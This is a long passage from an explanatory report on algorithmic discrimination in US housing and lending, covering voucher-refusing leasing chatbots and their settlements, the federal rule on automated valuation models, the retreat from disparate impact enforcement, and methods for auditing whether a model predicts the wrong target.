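The second settlement went further. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026), Tenant Turner removed the features that could identify or filter out voucher holders when they schedule their own tours. It also agreed to pay the three groups $85,000 and require new advertisers to certify that they follow fair housing laws. The company denied that landlords had used its platform to discriminate and said voucher holders could always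 contact landlords directly.

In a similar case, Open Communities (2024), a fair housing group near Chicago, sued the large apartment company Harbor Group and the software company PERQ in September 2023. Elizabeth Richardson, a renter, had asked Harbor Group's leasing chatbot about her voucher, and the chatbot replied that the company would not accept it. Open Communities then investigated the chatbot's answers at more than 100 properties and alleged that it gave a blanket refusal to renters with vouchers.

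The case settled without a trial within about four months, for an undisclosed sum. Harbor Group agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income, and to let Open Communities monitor it for two years. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports that Harbor Group had to disclose its voucher applications and denials in eight states, and that PERQ accepted limits on its bot's answers for all its clients. Data on denials are more useful than a promise about the bot because they can show whether employees have started refusing vouchers themselves.

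Monterose (2023), in *DC AG, Civil Rights Group Settle Voucher Bias Claims*, reports that the property management software company Entrata, a developer, a building owner and two management companies agreed to pay $235,000 in a similar settlement in Washington, DC.

The failure in these cases is simpler than in SafeRent's. The software applied a rule that landlords had asked for, without a learned model. The rule turned away people whose rent a public agency would mostly pay, so it was a poor one even for a landlord who wanted reliable rent. Anyone could find it by posing as a renter and reading the answer, and it was easy to remove because it was a single condition. The SafeRent Score is harder to test this way, because a tester who gets a low score can't tell whether the cause is the score ignoring their voucher, an old debt or something else.

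Removing the condition lets voucher holders book a viewing, but a landlord who doesn't want voucher tenants can still turn them down after the tour, and a test of the website won't detect this.

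## What do US rules require of these models?

US regulators now require mortgage lenders to keep testing the models they use to value homes. This lets regulators act before someone loses a home or a loan, whereas a lawsuit usually starts afterward. Regulators have no comparable rule for tenant screening scores, so screening companies mainly face general laws on discrimination and credit reports.

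### Where the valuation rule came from

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to write quality control standards for AVMs used in mortgage lending. Six agencies proposed a rule in June 2023, received about 50 comments and adopted it largely as proposed in August 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). The rule took effect on October 1, 2025, according to FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024).

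The six agencies are three bank regulators (the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation), the credit union regulator, the CFPB and FHFA. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can also enforce the rule against companies under their jurisdiction.

The rule also covers companies that package mortgages into securities, such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agencies cite the financial crisis as a warning, because lenders who could resell a mortgage had stopped caring whether it was sound. If the company that buys the loan overvalues the home, the lender has little reason to be more careful.

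### Which valuations does the rule cover?

The rule applies when a lender, a mortgage broker or an issuer of mortgage securities uses an AVM to determine the value of a borrower's main home. The home can be a condominium or a manufactured home, and the loan can be for a business, as long as the home is the collateral.

| Use of an AVM | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to make a mortgage or home equity loan | Yes |
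| Changing the terms of a loan, or freezing a home equity line of credit | Yes |
| Deciding whether to waive an appraisal | Yes, to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac rather than the lender |
| Preparing an "evaluation", a simpler valuation for loans that don't require an appraisal | Yes |
| Helping a licensed appraiser prepare an appraisal | No |
| Checking a finished appraisal | No |
| Monitoring the value of homes behind existing loans | No |
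| Valuing a vacation home | No |

Opendoor isn't making a mortgage when it buys a home, so its offers are outside the rule too.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have to control the quality of the AVMs they use for appraisal waivers, but the rule doesn't apply when they use an AVM to check an appraiser's work. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover these checks so that the checks would catch discriminatory appraisals. A bad check can also do harm, because a model that undervalues homes in one neighborhood will flag accurate appraisals there as too high, and appraisers may learn to appraise those homes for less. The agencies that wrote the rule replied that the law concerns models that determine a value, and a check reviews a value someone else has already determined.

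The agencies excluded appraisers' use of AVMs because professional standards already require appraisers to reach a value they can support without the model. But the studies of contract prices show that appraisers easily move toward a number they have already seen.

The most important part of the rule is probably its coverage of appraisal waivers. When a lender asks for a waiver, it submits the contract price or, for a refinance, an estimate of the home's value. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac then uses its own models to decide whether that figure is acceptable. Suppose the company accepts any price up to 5% above its model's estimate, and a home is worth $200,000. If the model values it at $180,000, the limit is $189,000, so a buyer who has agreed to a fair price has to pay for an appraisal. If the model values it at $230,000, the limit is $241,500, so a buyer who has agreed to pay $240,000 gets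 the waiver, and no appraiser warns that the price is 20% too high.

The rule places no direct duties on AVM developers, although they are the ones who can change a model's target or loss function. Several commenters said the burden should fall on developers because lenders have no control over how developers build the models. The agencies answered that Congress had put the duty on lenders and issuers, who could work with their vendors as they do to comply with other rules.

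### Five standards and no numbers

Lenders and issuers must have policies, practices, procedures and control systems that make sure their AVMs meet five standards. The examples in this table don't come from the rule.

| Standard | Example of a failure | What the lender still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A high level of confidence in the estimates | The typical error is 3% in new suburbs and 15% in older neighborhoods | How large an error is acceptable |
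| Protection against data manipulation | Someone adds a bedroom to a home's record to raise its value | Which changes to check |
| Seeking to avoid conflicts of interest | A loan officer paid by commission picks the model with the highest estimate | Who may choose the model |
| Random sample testing and reviews | The lender tests the model only on homes with an asking price | Which homes to sample and what to compare the estimates with |
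| Compliance with nondiscrimination laws | The model undervalues homes in Black neighborhoods | Which differences to test for |

The conflict of interest in the table can do harm even when every model is unbiased and testing each one separately would reveal no problem. Suppose a loan officer can choose among three AVMs whose errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 7%. The highest of the three estimates will be about 5.9% too high on average, or $17,800 on a $300,000 home. Real AVMs share much of their data, so the gain from picking the highest would be smaller.

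The rule does not set a maximum error, a minimum sample size or a schedule for testing. It only imposes a duty to "seek to" avoid conflicts of interest. The agencies had accidentally dropped the words "seek to" from the proposed text and restored them to match the law.

Most commenters liked this flexibility. The agencies reasoned that a small credit union and Fannie Mae need different controls, and that many lenders already follow guidance on models and outside vendors. They also thought detailed requirements would raise costs and become unmanageable as AVM technology rapidly changed.

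A minority of commenters wanted more detail. One thought community banks might prefer clear instructions, and others asked for common confidence scores and standards for deciding whether an AVM suits a particular loan. Another wanted the agencies to turn their existing appraisal guidance into binding rules. The agencies declined because guidance is easier to update. They added that lenders whose regulators had not issued the guidance "may still look to" it.

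The case for flexibility is stronger for testing methods than for reporting results. Regulators could let each lender choose its own method and still require all of them to report a few common figures, such as the median error and the share of valuations more than 10% off. Two commenters proposed a mix of this kind, with some standard tests and reports. The agencies said that uniformity could interfere with appropriate uses of AVMs, but a common report wouldn't stop anyone from improving a model. Without one, a lender can comply with the rule while borrowers don't know how accurate its model is.

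### The dispute over nondiscrimination

Congress wrote four of the standards and let the agencies add any other factor they considered appropriate. The agencies used this power to add nondiscrimination.

Supporters said that AVMs can learn bias from their training data. One argued that nondiscrimination should count as part of a model's performance, like accuracy. Others expected AVMs to reduce bias because the models don't use a borrower's race, and thought the standard would make lenders more comfortable using them.

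Opponents said that the standard repeated existing law, that AVM bias wasn't common, and that the cost could drive small lenders back to appraisals. One warned that this would discourage mortgage lending in rural areas. Another feared that borrowers would use the standard to sue for damages under a consumer lending law, because the CFPB was placing its version of the rule among that law's regulations. The CFPB responded that its authority came from a different law.

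The standard repeats existing law, but it also requires lenders to have a procedure for preventing discrimination. A regulator can therefore object to a lender that has no such procedure, even if it can't show that the lender discriminated.

Small lenders have a stronger complaint, because they may make too few loans to detect a modest bias. Suppose a community bank uses an AVM for 200 loans a year, 20 of them in majority-Black neighborhoods, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10%. Even if the bank had a sale price for every home, a difference in average error of less than about 4.6 percentage points would not be statistically significant. The 2% undervaluation that Ambrose and colleagues found would be too small to distinguish from chance. A vendor that values homes for hundreds of lenders could detect it much more easily.

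Commenters suggested an industry body to set standards and an independent company to test the models. The agencies said lenders were free to use both but did not require either, and lenders remain responsible for the models they buy.

Lenders also don't know exactly what to test for. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Finalize Automated Valuation Model Rule* (2024) notes that regulators gave no guidance on how to make AVMs comply with fair lending law. The agencies considered existing guidance sufficient, but the documents they listed cover lending in general, and one dates from 1994. The National Association of Realtors (NAR) wanted HUD guidance or a court precedent to fill a "void of legal clarity," according to its *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*.

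The notice also does not define what counts as a discriminatory AVM. The agencies worry about models that repeat "historical patterns of discrimination," but they do not say whether a lender should depart from the market price to avoid repeating them. A lender that did so would have to explain how the estimate still met the confidence standard.

### The rule's first year

Regulators do not appear to have amended the rule or taken public enforcement action in the 14 months since it took effect. Bank examiners mostly work in private, so they may have criticized some lenders without the public knowing.

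The Trump administration wants lenders to use more AVMs. On March 13, 2026, the president signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs regulators to modernize appraisal rules, for example by expanding alternative valuation models and cutting unnecessary appraisal requirements for low-risk loans. The order itself asks agencies only to "consider" these changes where the law allows, as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026). Financial Services Perspectives (2026) also concluded that the order's immediate legal effect is limited.

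If regulators follow the order, more home loans will depend on AVMs, so the quality control rule will matter more. Auditors will also have fewer new appraisals to compare the models with.

### How the disparate impact test works

The nondiscrimination standard requires compliance with "applicable" laws, mainly the Fair Housing Act and ECOA. The Fair Housing Act covers home appraisals. ECOA covers every part of a credit transaction, including how a lender values the collateral. Its regulation also forbids discrimination based on the race of people in the home's neighborhood.

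Both laws forbid intentional discrimination, such as lowering a home's value because its owner is Black. Developers rarely give a model race as an input, so the more useful theory against a model has been disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. HUD set out a test for it in a 2013 regulation, which Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) describes as "burden-shifting" because each side has something to prove:

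1. The person challenging a practice must prove that it causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the challenger can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest.

Suppose a landlord screens applicants with a score, and 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants pass. Applicants sue, and the landlord replies that the score helps avoid unpaid rent. If the score predicts eviction filings instead, the applicants can argue that it isn't a good way to avoid unpaid rent. They could also propose a score trained on rent payments that 80% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants would pass, with no more unpaid rent among accepted tenants. They would have a strong case, but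 would need data that usually only the screening company or its customers have.

A specification failure can therefore help prove disparate impact, but it isn't illegal by itself. A score that predicts the wrong outcome doesn't violate this test if it rejects good tenants of every race equally often, even though it wastes the landlord's money and keeps people out of homes. A score that predicts the right outcome can lawfully reject one group more often if the landlord needs it and nobody can find a good alternative.

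In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A nonprofit had argued that Texas kept segregation in place by awarding too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black parts of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. The Court relied partly on the act's wording, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.

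The Court also limited these claims. A plaintiff must show a statistical disparity and identify a policy that causes it. The Court wanted judges to look for "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" and to let defendants explain what their policies are for. These limits suit a case about a model fairly well, because a score or a cutoff is a specific policy, and an expert with access to the model can measure how many people each one excludes.

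### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that calls for ending disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." The order argues that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and that disparate impact makes employers and others look guilty whenever outcomes differ.

In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact. HUD decided to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for organizations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

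On January 14, HUD (2026) proposed removing the disparate impact test from its regulations and leaving disparate impact questions to the courts. In 2020, during Trump's first term, HUD issued a version of the test that would have made claims harder to prove, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it before it took effect. The Biden administration restored the 2013 version in 2023.

The 2013 test puts the first burden of proof on the person who sues, so HUD's proposal is inaccurate when it describes the old rules as presuming discrimination from "any variance in outcomes." The agency has a better argument in *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret laws themselves rather than defer to agencies. HUD reasons that its regulation no longer carries special weight in court and has fallen behind the case law.

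But a regulation can be useful even if judges don't have to follow it, because it tells landlords, lenders and HUD's own investigators what each side has to prove. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) points out that without this guidance, courts would have to decide which claims are viable. Different courts could then apply different tests to the same national screening score.

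HUD also gave the public 30 days to comment instead of the usual 60, partly because it said the change would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. If that is right, the change can't save landlords much either. In *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, Kelly (2026), a lawyer at Nixon Peabody, likewise expects little relief for housing providers and advises them to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. The article's title is premature, however, because HUD does not appear to have finalized the repeal by early December 2026.

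The CFPB's ECOA regulation stopped recognizing disparate impact on July 21, 2026. The bureau argues that ECOA has no equivalent of the phrase "otherwise make unavailable," which the Supreme Court relied on in 2015. Supporters of the old regulation reply that federal regulators had applied disparate impact to credit since the 1970s. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. FHFA has also repealed its fair lending regulation for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to both companies.

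### The same standard, with less behind it

None of these changes altered the text of the AVM rule. But its nondiscrimination standard refers to other laws, so it requires less of lenders when those laws become weaker.

| Law | Models it can reach | Disparate impact in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | AVMs and tenant screening scores | Courts still hear claims; HUD has proposed removing its test |
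| ECOA | AVMs that lenders use | The CFPB's regulation no longer recognizes it |
| State civil rights laws | Depends on the state | Some states recognize it |

Suppose a lender's AVM undervalues homes in Black neighborhoods by 5%, although race is not an input and nobody intended the result. Before July 2026, the lender could face disparate impact claims under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. Now a regulator that follows the CFPB's reading of ECOA would find no violation of it. A homeowner who lost a loan could still sue under the Fair Housing Act, and the lender would have to justify the model.

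The lender therefore still has a reason to test its AVM, but it comes more from possible lawsuits than from its regulator. Lawsuits are a weaker incentive because a homeowner who gets a low valuation usually doesn't know how the model treated other neighborhoods, while an examiner can ask for the lender's records without waiting for a complaint.

If a later administration restores disparate impact to the ECOA regulation, lenders will have to account for it in their AVM procedures again. The AVM rule would not need to change, because it refers to applicable law.

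Private enforcement has weakened too. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* counts 20,805 housing discrimination complaints handled by private fair housing groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024. The alliance argues that discrimination did not fall, and says federal attempts to cut funding forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services. That explanation is plausible, but the count alone can't confirm it. HUD and the Justice Department also refused to give the alliance their complaint data, for the first time since it began these reports in 1996.

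### Tenant screening lost its federal guidance

No federal rule requires a screening company to show that its score predicts unpaid rent. HUD came closest in 2024 with guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening. It advised landlords and screening companies to use relevant records, let applicants challenge mistakes, and test complex models for discrimination.

HUD has since withdrawn that guidance. The National Apartment Association, which represents landlords, reports that HUD revoked guidance documents because it considered them inconsistent with the text of the Fair Housing Act. In November 2025, HUD also sent public housing agencies and owners new instructions on screening for criminal records. The CFPB withdrew many guidance documents in May 2025, including its 2021 warning against matching records to applicants by name alone.

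Guidance doesn't create legal duties, so withdrawing it doesn't make these practices lawful. The FCRA still requires screening companies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. In February 2026, the appeals court in the CrimSAFE case also confirmed that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies. But the industry has lost official advice on how to avoid a violation, including advice to test its models.

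### What can the states do?

States can keep disparate impact in their own civil rights laws regardless of what federal agencies decide. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency wrote into its regulations a disparate impact test that covers housing, lending and other fields. California has had a similar regulation for housing since 2020.

Another California law, in force since 2024, directly addresses the complaint in Louis v. SafeRent. A landlord who wants to use the credit history of an applicant with a government rent subsidy must let the applicant offer other evidence that she can pay her share of the rent. This law comes closer than any of the federal rules to correcting the target of a screening decision, but it doesn't require a company to rebuild its score, and it helps only applicants who have other evidence.

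The Massachusetts attorney general warned in 2024 that the state's existing consumer protection and civil rights laws apply to AI. Her office then applied those laws to the student loan company Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle claims that included disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. One complaint was that Earnest's underwriting model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The case didn't involve housing, but the same objection would apply to a tenant screening score based on the eviction rate in an applicant's last neighborhood.

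Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader. It covered important decisions about housing and lending, among other things, and required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and kept debating its requirements, so the 2024 text may not reflect companies' current duties.

On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance on civil rights law, including in housing and lending. According to NFHA (2026), they affirmed that federal and state protections remain enforceable and promised to keep enforcing them. The guidance does not create new law, but it may matter to AVM users because state attorneys general are among the officials who can enforce the federal AVM rule.

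State enforcement will leave gaps, as the Massachusetts settlement with Tenant Turner did. A borrower in a state with weaker laws may get an estimate from the same automated valuation model as borrowers elsewhere but have only the Fair Housing Act to rely on.

### A study of appraisal data

Section 704 of the ROAD to Housing Act, which took effect in July 2026, orders a study of whether the government should collect appraisal data and release it to the public. Releasing the data could make valuations easier to check.

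One commenter on the AVM rule had similarly asked regulators to release loan-level records from the Uniform Appraisal Dataset so that researchers could evaluate AVMs and look for less discriminatory alternatives. Because the records describe homes' interiors, they could also help settle the dispute over their condition.

Privacy is the main difficulty. Researchers would need a home's location to match its appraisal with a later sale, but anyone who knows the address can usually find out who owns the home. The government could give approved researchers access to the full records and publish a less detailed version, but this would exclude many of the journalists and small advocacy groups that look for discrimination.

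Even with better appraisal data, researchers would need a lender's AVM estimates for the same homes to test the model. The AVM rule doesn't require lenders or vendors to publish those estimates.

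## Which audit methods can detect a wrong objective?

An auditor can find a wrong objective only by comparing the model with something other than the outcome its developers trained it to predict. Most of the common audit methods don't do this, although they find other problems.

| Method | What the auditor does | Data and access needed | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | Compares predictions with outcomes kept out of training | Predictions and recorded outcomes | Overfitting, weak predictions | A wrong target |
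| Ratio study | Divides valuations by sale prices, then compares cheap and expensive homes | Valuations and sales, but not the model | Regressivity | Discrimination in the prices, errors on unsold homes |
| Comparison by group | Compares approvals or errors between groups | Decisions and each person's group | A disparity and its size | The cause of the disparity |
| Altered applications | Submits an application twice, changing one fact | Permission to run the model, or testers who apply | Use of a forbidden fact, neglect of a relevant one | A wrong target |
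| Search for a less discriminatory alternative | Trains many models and compares their performance and disparities | Training data, usually held by the company | An avoidable disparity | A wrong target, if it is also the measure of performance |
| Review of the target | Compares scores with a second outcome that is closer to the stated goal | Scores linked to that outcome, person by person | A wrong target | Flaws that both outcomes share |

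A model that copies asking prices can also get a misleadingly good PRD and PRB in a ratio study.

### Why can't an accuracy test reveal a wrong target?

Suppose two cities have tenants with identical files and identical eviction filings. Every filing in the first city follows months of missed rent, but half of those in the second concern rent that arrived a week late. A score trained on filings will predict filings equally well in both cities, but it will be much worse at predicting unpaid rent in the second. More test data of the same kind won't reveal this difference, because nothing in the data distinguishes the cities.

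Let Y be the recorded target and Y* the outcome people care about, both yes-or-no. An accuracy test measures e, the share of people for whom the prediction differs from Y. Let d be the share for whom Y differs from Y*. The model's error on the real goal then satisfies

|d − e| ≤ error on Y* ≤ d + e.

If a model mispredicts its label for 5% of people (e), and the label differs from the real goal (Y*) for 20% (d), the model is wrong about the real goal for between 15% and 25% of people. The accuracy test measures only e. To estimate d, the auditor has to collect Y* for at least a sample of people.

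*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a model that Britain's welfare department wanted to use to detect fraud. The model's target was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which included honest mistakes. A test against that target would count flagging a claimant who had made an honest mistake as a success. Outside investigators later found that the model made more errors for some groups than others, including groups defined by age and disability.

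### The health-care audit that compared two targets

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of a model's target. It examined a widely used commercial risk score at a large academic hospital, which used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for a program of extra care. The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, the model's inputs and objective, insurance claims and medical records.

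The researchers first compared the scores with cost, the training target, and found little difference by race. Among patients with the median score, care later cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so a model that predicted cost accurately would underestimate their needs.

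The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because it counts only the conditions a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients had more undiagnosed conditions, the true gap was larger. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked blood pressure and laboratory results, and Black patients were sicker on those measures too.

To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. None used race as an input. The table covers the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

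| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well on the other models' targets, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Doctors' judgment corrected little of this. They could enroll patients with lower scores, but 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

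The score's manufacturer confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was predictable, because the new target included health and the test counted illnesses. But the company did not change the model's inputs or training process.

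*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a target. This is true of a test that only measures whether the score predicts spending. But the comparison with chronic conditions also tested predictive validity, and it revealed the problem because the researchers chose a different outcome.

Such a comparison may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* re-examined the same three targets with a method called AEquity and identified the least biased one using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available. The developers still needed records of all three outcomes.

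### A made-up audit of a tenant score

Suppose a large landlord accepts all 1,000 applicants for a year, so the auditor can see how each one does. This avoids the selective labels problem, but real landlords rarely do it. Half of the applicants have vouchers and pay $405 of the $1,500 rent, and the rest pay all of it.

The auditor then checks which applicants a tenant score would have recommended. The score predicts eviction filings using only credit and eviction records, and recommends the 600 applicants with the lowest predicted risk.

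| Applicants | Number | Score's decision | Filings | Unpaid rent | Unpaid rent per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher, good file | 200 | Accept | 8 | $8,000 | $40 |
| Voucher, poor file | 300 | Reject | 60 | $36,000 | $120 |
| No voucher, good file, rent up to half of income | 250 | Accept | 10 | $25,000 | $100 |
| No voucher, good file, rent over half of income | 150 | Accept | 6 | $150,000 | $1,000 |
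| No voucher, poor file | 100 | Reject | 20 | $80,000 | $800 |

The score predicts filings well. The filing rate is 20% among rejected applicants and 4% among accepted applicants, and both rates are the same for applicants with and without vouchers. But accepted applicants leave an average of $305 unpaid, compared with $290 for rejected applicants, so choosing applicants at random would reduce unpaid rent slightly more than using the score.

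The landlord often filed against voucher holders over small debts, but filed against only six of the 150 tenants who paid over half of their income in rent. Of those 150 tenants, 25 left owing $6,000 each. The score missed these losses because it had no data on vouchers or income and its target did not include unpaid rent.

The auditor now adds data on vouchers and income and trains a new score to predict unpaid rent. We assume that the score correctly estimates the average for each row in the table but can't distinguish between applicants in the same row. Using it to fill 600 apartments means accepting everyone in the two rows with the smallest losses, then half of the voucher holders with poor files.

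| Result | Score trained on filings | Score trained on unpaid rent |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher holders accepted | 40% | 70% |
| Other applicants accepted | 80% | 50% |
| Filings among accepted tenants | 24 | 48 |
| Unpaid rent among accepted tenants | $183,000 | $51,000 |

The new score cuts unpaid rent by 72% but doubles filings. If each extra filing cost the landlord $2,000 in court fees and repairs, the new score would still save $84,000. An auditor who tested both scores only on filings would choose the old one.

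The new target and the new data are both necessary here. Adding data on vouchers and income to the old score would not change its decisions, because filing rates in the example depend only on the applicant's file. Training on unpaid rent without the new data would barely help, because tenants with good and poor files leave similar amounts unpaid on average.

A better target also doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. In this example, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20 but reverses direction, and the new score rejects 150 people who already struggle to afford the rent. The landlord or a court would still have to decide whether these results are acceptable.

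### What if nobody recorded the goal?

Few auditors have such complete rent records. Coston proposes a test that needs only some acceptable stand-ins for the goal and one outcome that the model should not be predicting, such as race. The auditor:

1. rescales the score separately for each outcome, using a held-out sample;
2. calculates each person's prediction error on each outcome;
3. tests whether the errors are larger for the forbidden outcome than for the acceptable ones.

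If they are, the model passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

Coston tried this on models that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The ordinary model passed for gender but not for race. Its predictions correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with first-year grades (0.22), which is a reason for concern.

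However, 93% of the students in the data were white. Predicting a 93% chance of being white for every student gives an average squared error of only 0.065, while predicting a 50% chance of above-median grades for every student gives 0.25. A model could therefore fail the test for race even if its predictions were unrelated to race. An auditor of a tenant score would face the same problem with any forbidden outcome that is very common or very rare.

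### What do group comparisons and altered applications reveal?

Comparing outcomes by group requires the least theory. In the made-up audit, voucher holders are accepted at half the rate of other applicants. This fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from employment law that treats a ratio below 80% as a possible sign of discrimination. But the ratio would be the same if voucher holders did leave more rent unpaid, so it can't establish on its own that the model's objective is wrong.

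Overall averages can also hide disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a public employment agency in Barcelona using about 497,000 records of candidates matched with vacancies. Men and women had almost identical results overall, but for jobs with mid-level salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. Because the software vendor withheld its matching logic and the agency did not systematically record what happened to candidates after shortlisting, an auditor could measure the disparity but not whether the search picked people who would do the job well.

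Controlling for other factors can hide a wrong target. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes New York's investigation of the Apple Card, which found no unlawful discrimination. The bank cited credit scores, debts, income and missed payments to explain its decisions about people who had complained. That is a relevant defense to a claim of unequal treatment, but it doesn't test whether those factors are the right measure of risk.

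The data a company shares may also be too poor for a reliable comparison. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predicted reoffending and health coverage. They found that removing or anonymizing data about individuals to protect privacy could greatly increase the auditor's errors. Summary counts can be enough to compare approval rates, but testing a second target requires linking each person's score to a new outcome.

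Auditors can also alter applications to test whether one fact changes the decision. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces this method to housing audits in which matched testers approached landlords and sellers, including large federal studies in the 1970s. Researchers later used written applications, which are cheaper and easier to control. For software, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) replaces the facts that reveal an applicant's group and checks whether the decision changes. Auditors need only permission to run the model.

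In the hypothetical audit, the auditor could run each file twice, once with a voucher and once without. Both versions would get the same score. Testers usually hope for equal treatment, but here it would show that the score ignores the voucher, which determines most of the tenant's rent. The test would not show that eviction filings are the wrong target. An outsider would also struggle to run it, because screening companies pull applicants' real credit files, which testers can't invent.

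If a model treats altered applications differently, that doesn't prove its target is wrong either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that this can happen even when the training labels are unbiased. These tests also cover only one stage of a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring experiments, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer.

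### Inferring race from a name and address

A comparison by race requires knowing each person's race. Mortgage lenders have to record it, but an auditor of a tenant score may have only names and addresses. Regulators and researchers often fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods. For surname s, neighborhood g and racial group r, with r′ running over all the groups,

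P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′).

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. One of them lives in a neighborhood that is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. The weights are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the estimated chance that this person is Black is 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%. If the neighborhood figures were reversed, the estimate would be 14%. An auditor who assigns each person to the most likely group will therefore count many Black residents of white neighborhoods as white.

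Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of the race-prediction method that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. It predicted the reported race correctly for 81% of them. But it labeled 32% of Black voters as white and only 65% as Black, and about 22% of the people it labeled Black were white.

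The researchers then matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters.

| Group | Reported race | Effect of mixing the groups alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Putting people in the wrong groups widened the Black gap, because both the errors and the premiums were related to where people lived. Such errors should otherwise shrink the gaps, since they make the groups look more alike. A valuation audit has the same weakness because home values also depend on location.

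Estimates of racial disparity can also be too low. In data from an online marketplace for small-business loans, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points using a common method based on each person's race probabilities, and 2.3 points using race inferred from images. Using probabilities instead of a single label for each person therefore doesn't solve the problem. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) notes that BISG reportedly works less well for younger people, who make up a large share of renters.

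An auditor can reduce the uncertainty by asking a sample of applicants for their race and measuring the errors directly. Without such a sample, reporting a range of possible disparities is safer than reporting a single number.

### How does the search for a less discriminatory alternative work?

The last step of the disparate impact test asks whether another policy would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. For a model, the search usually has four steps:

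1. Choose a measure of performance and a measure of disparity.
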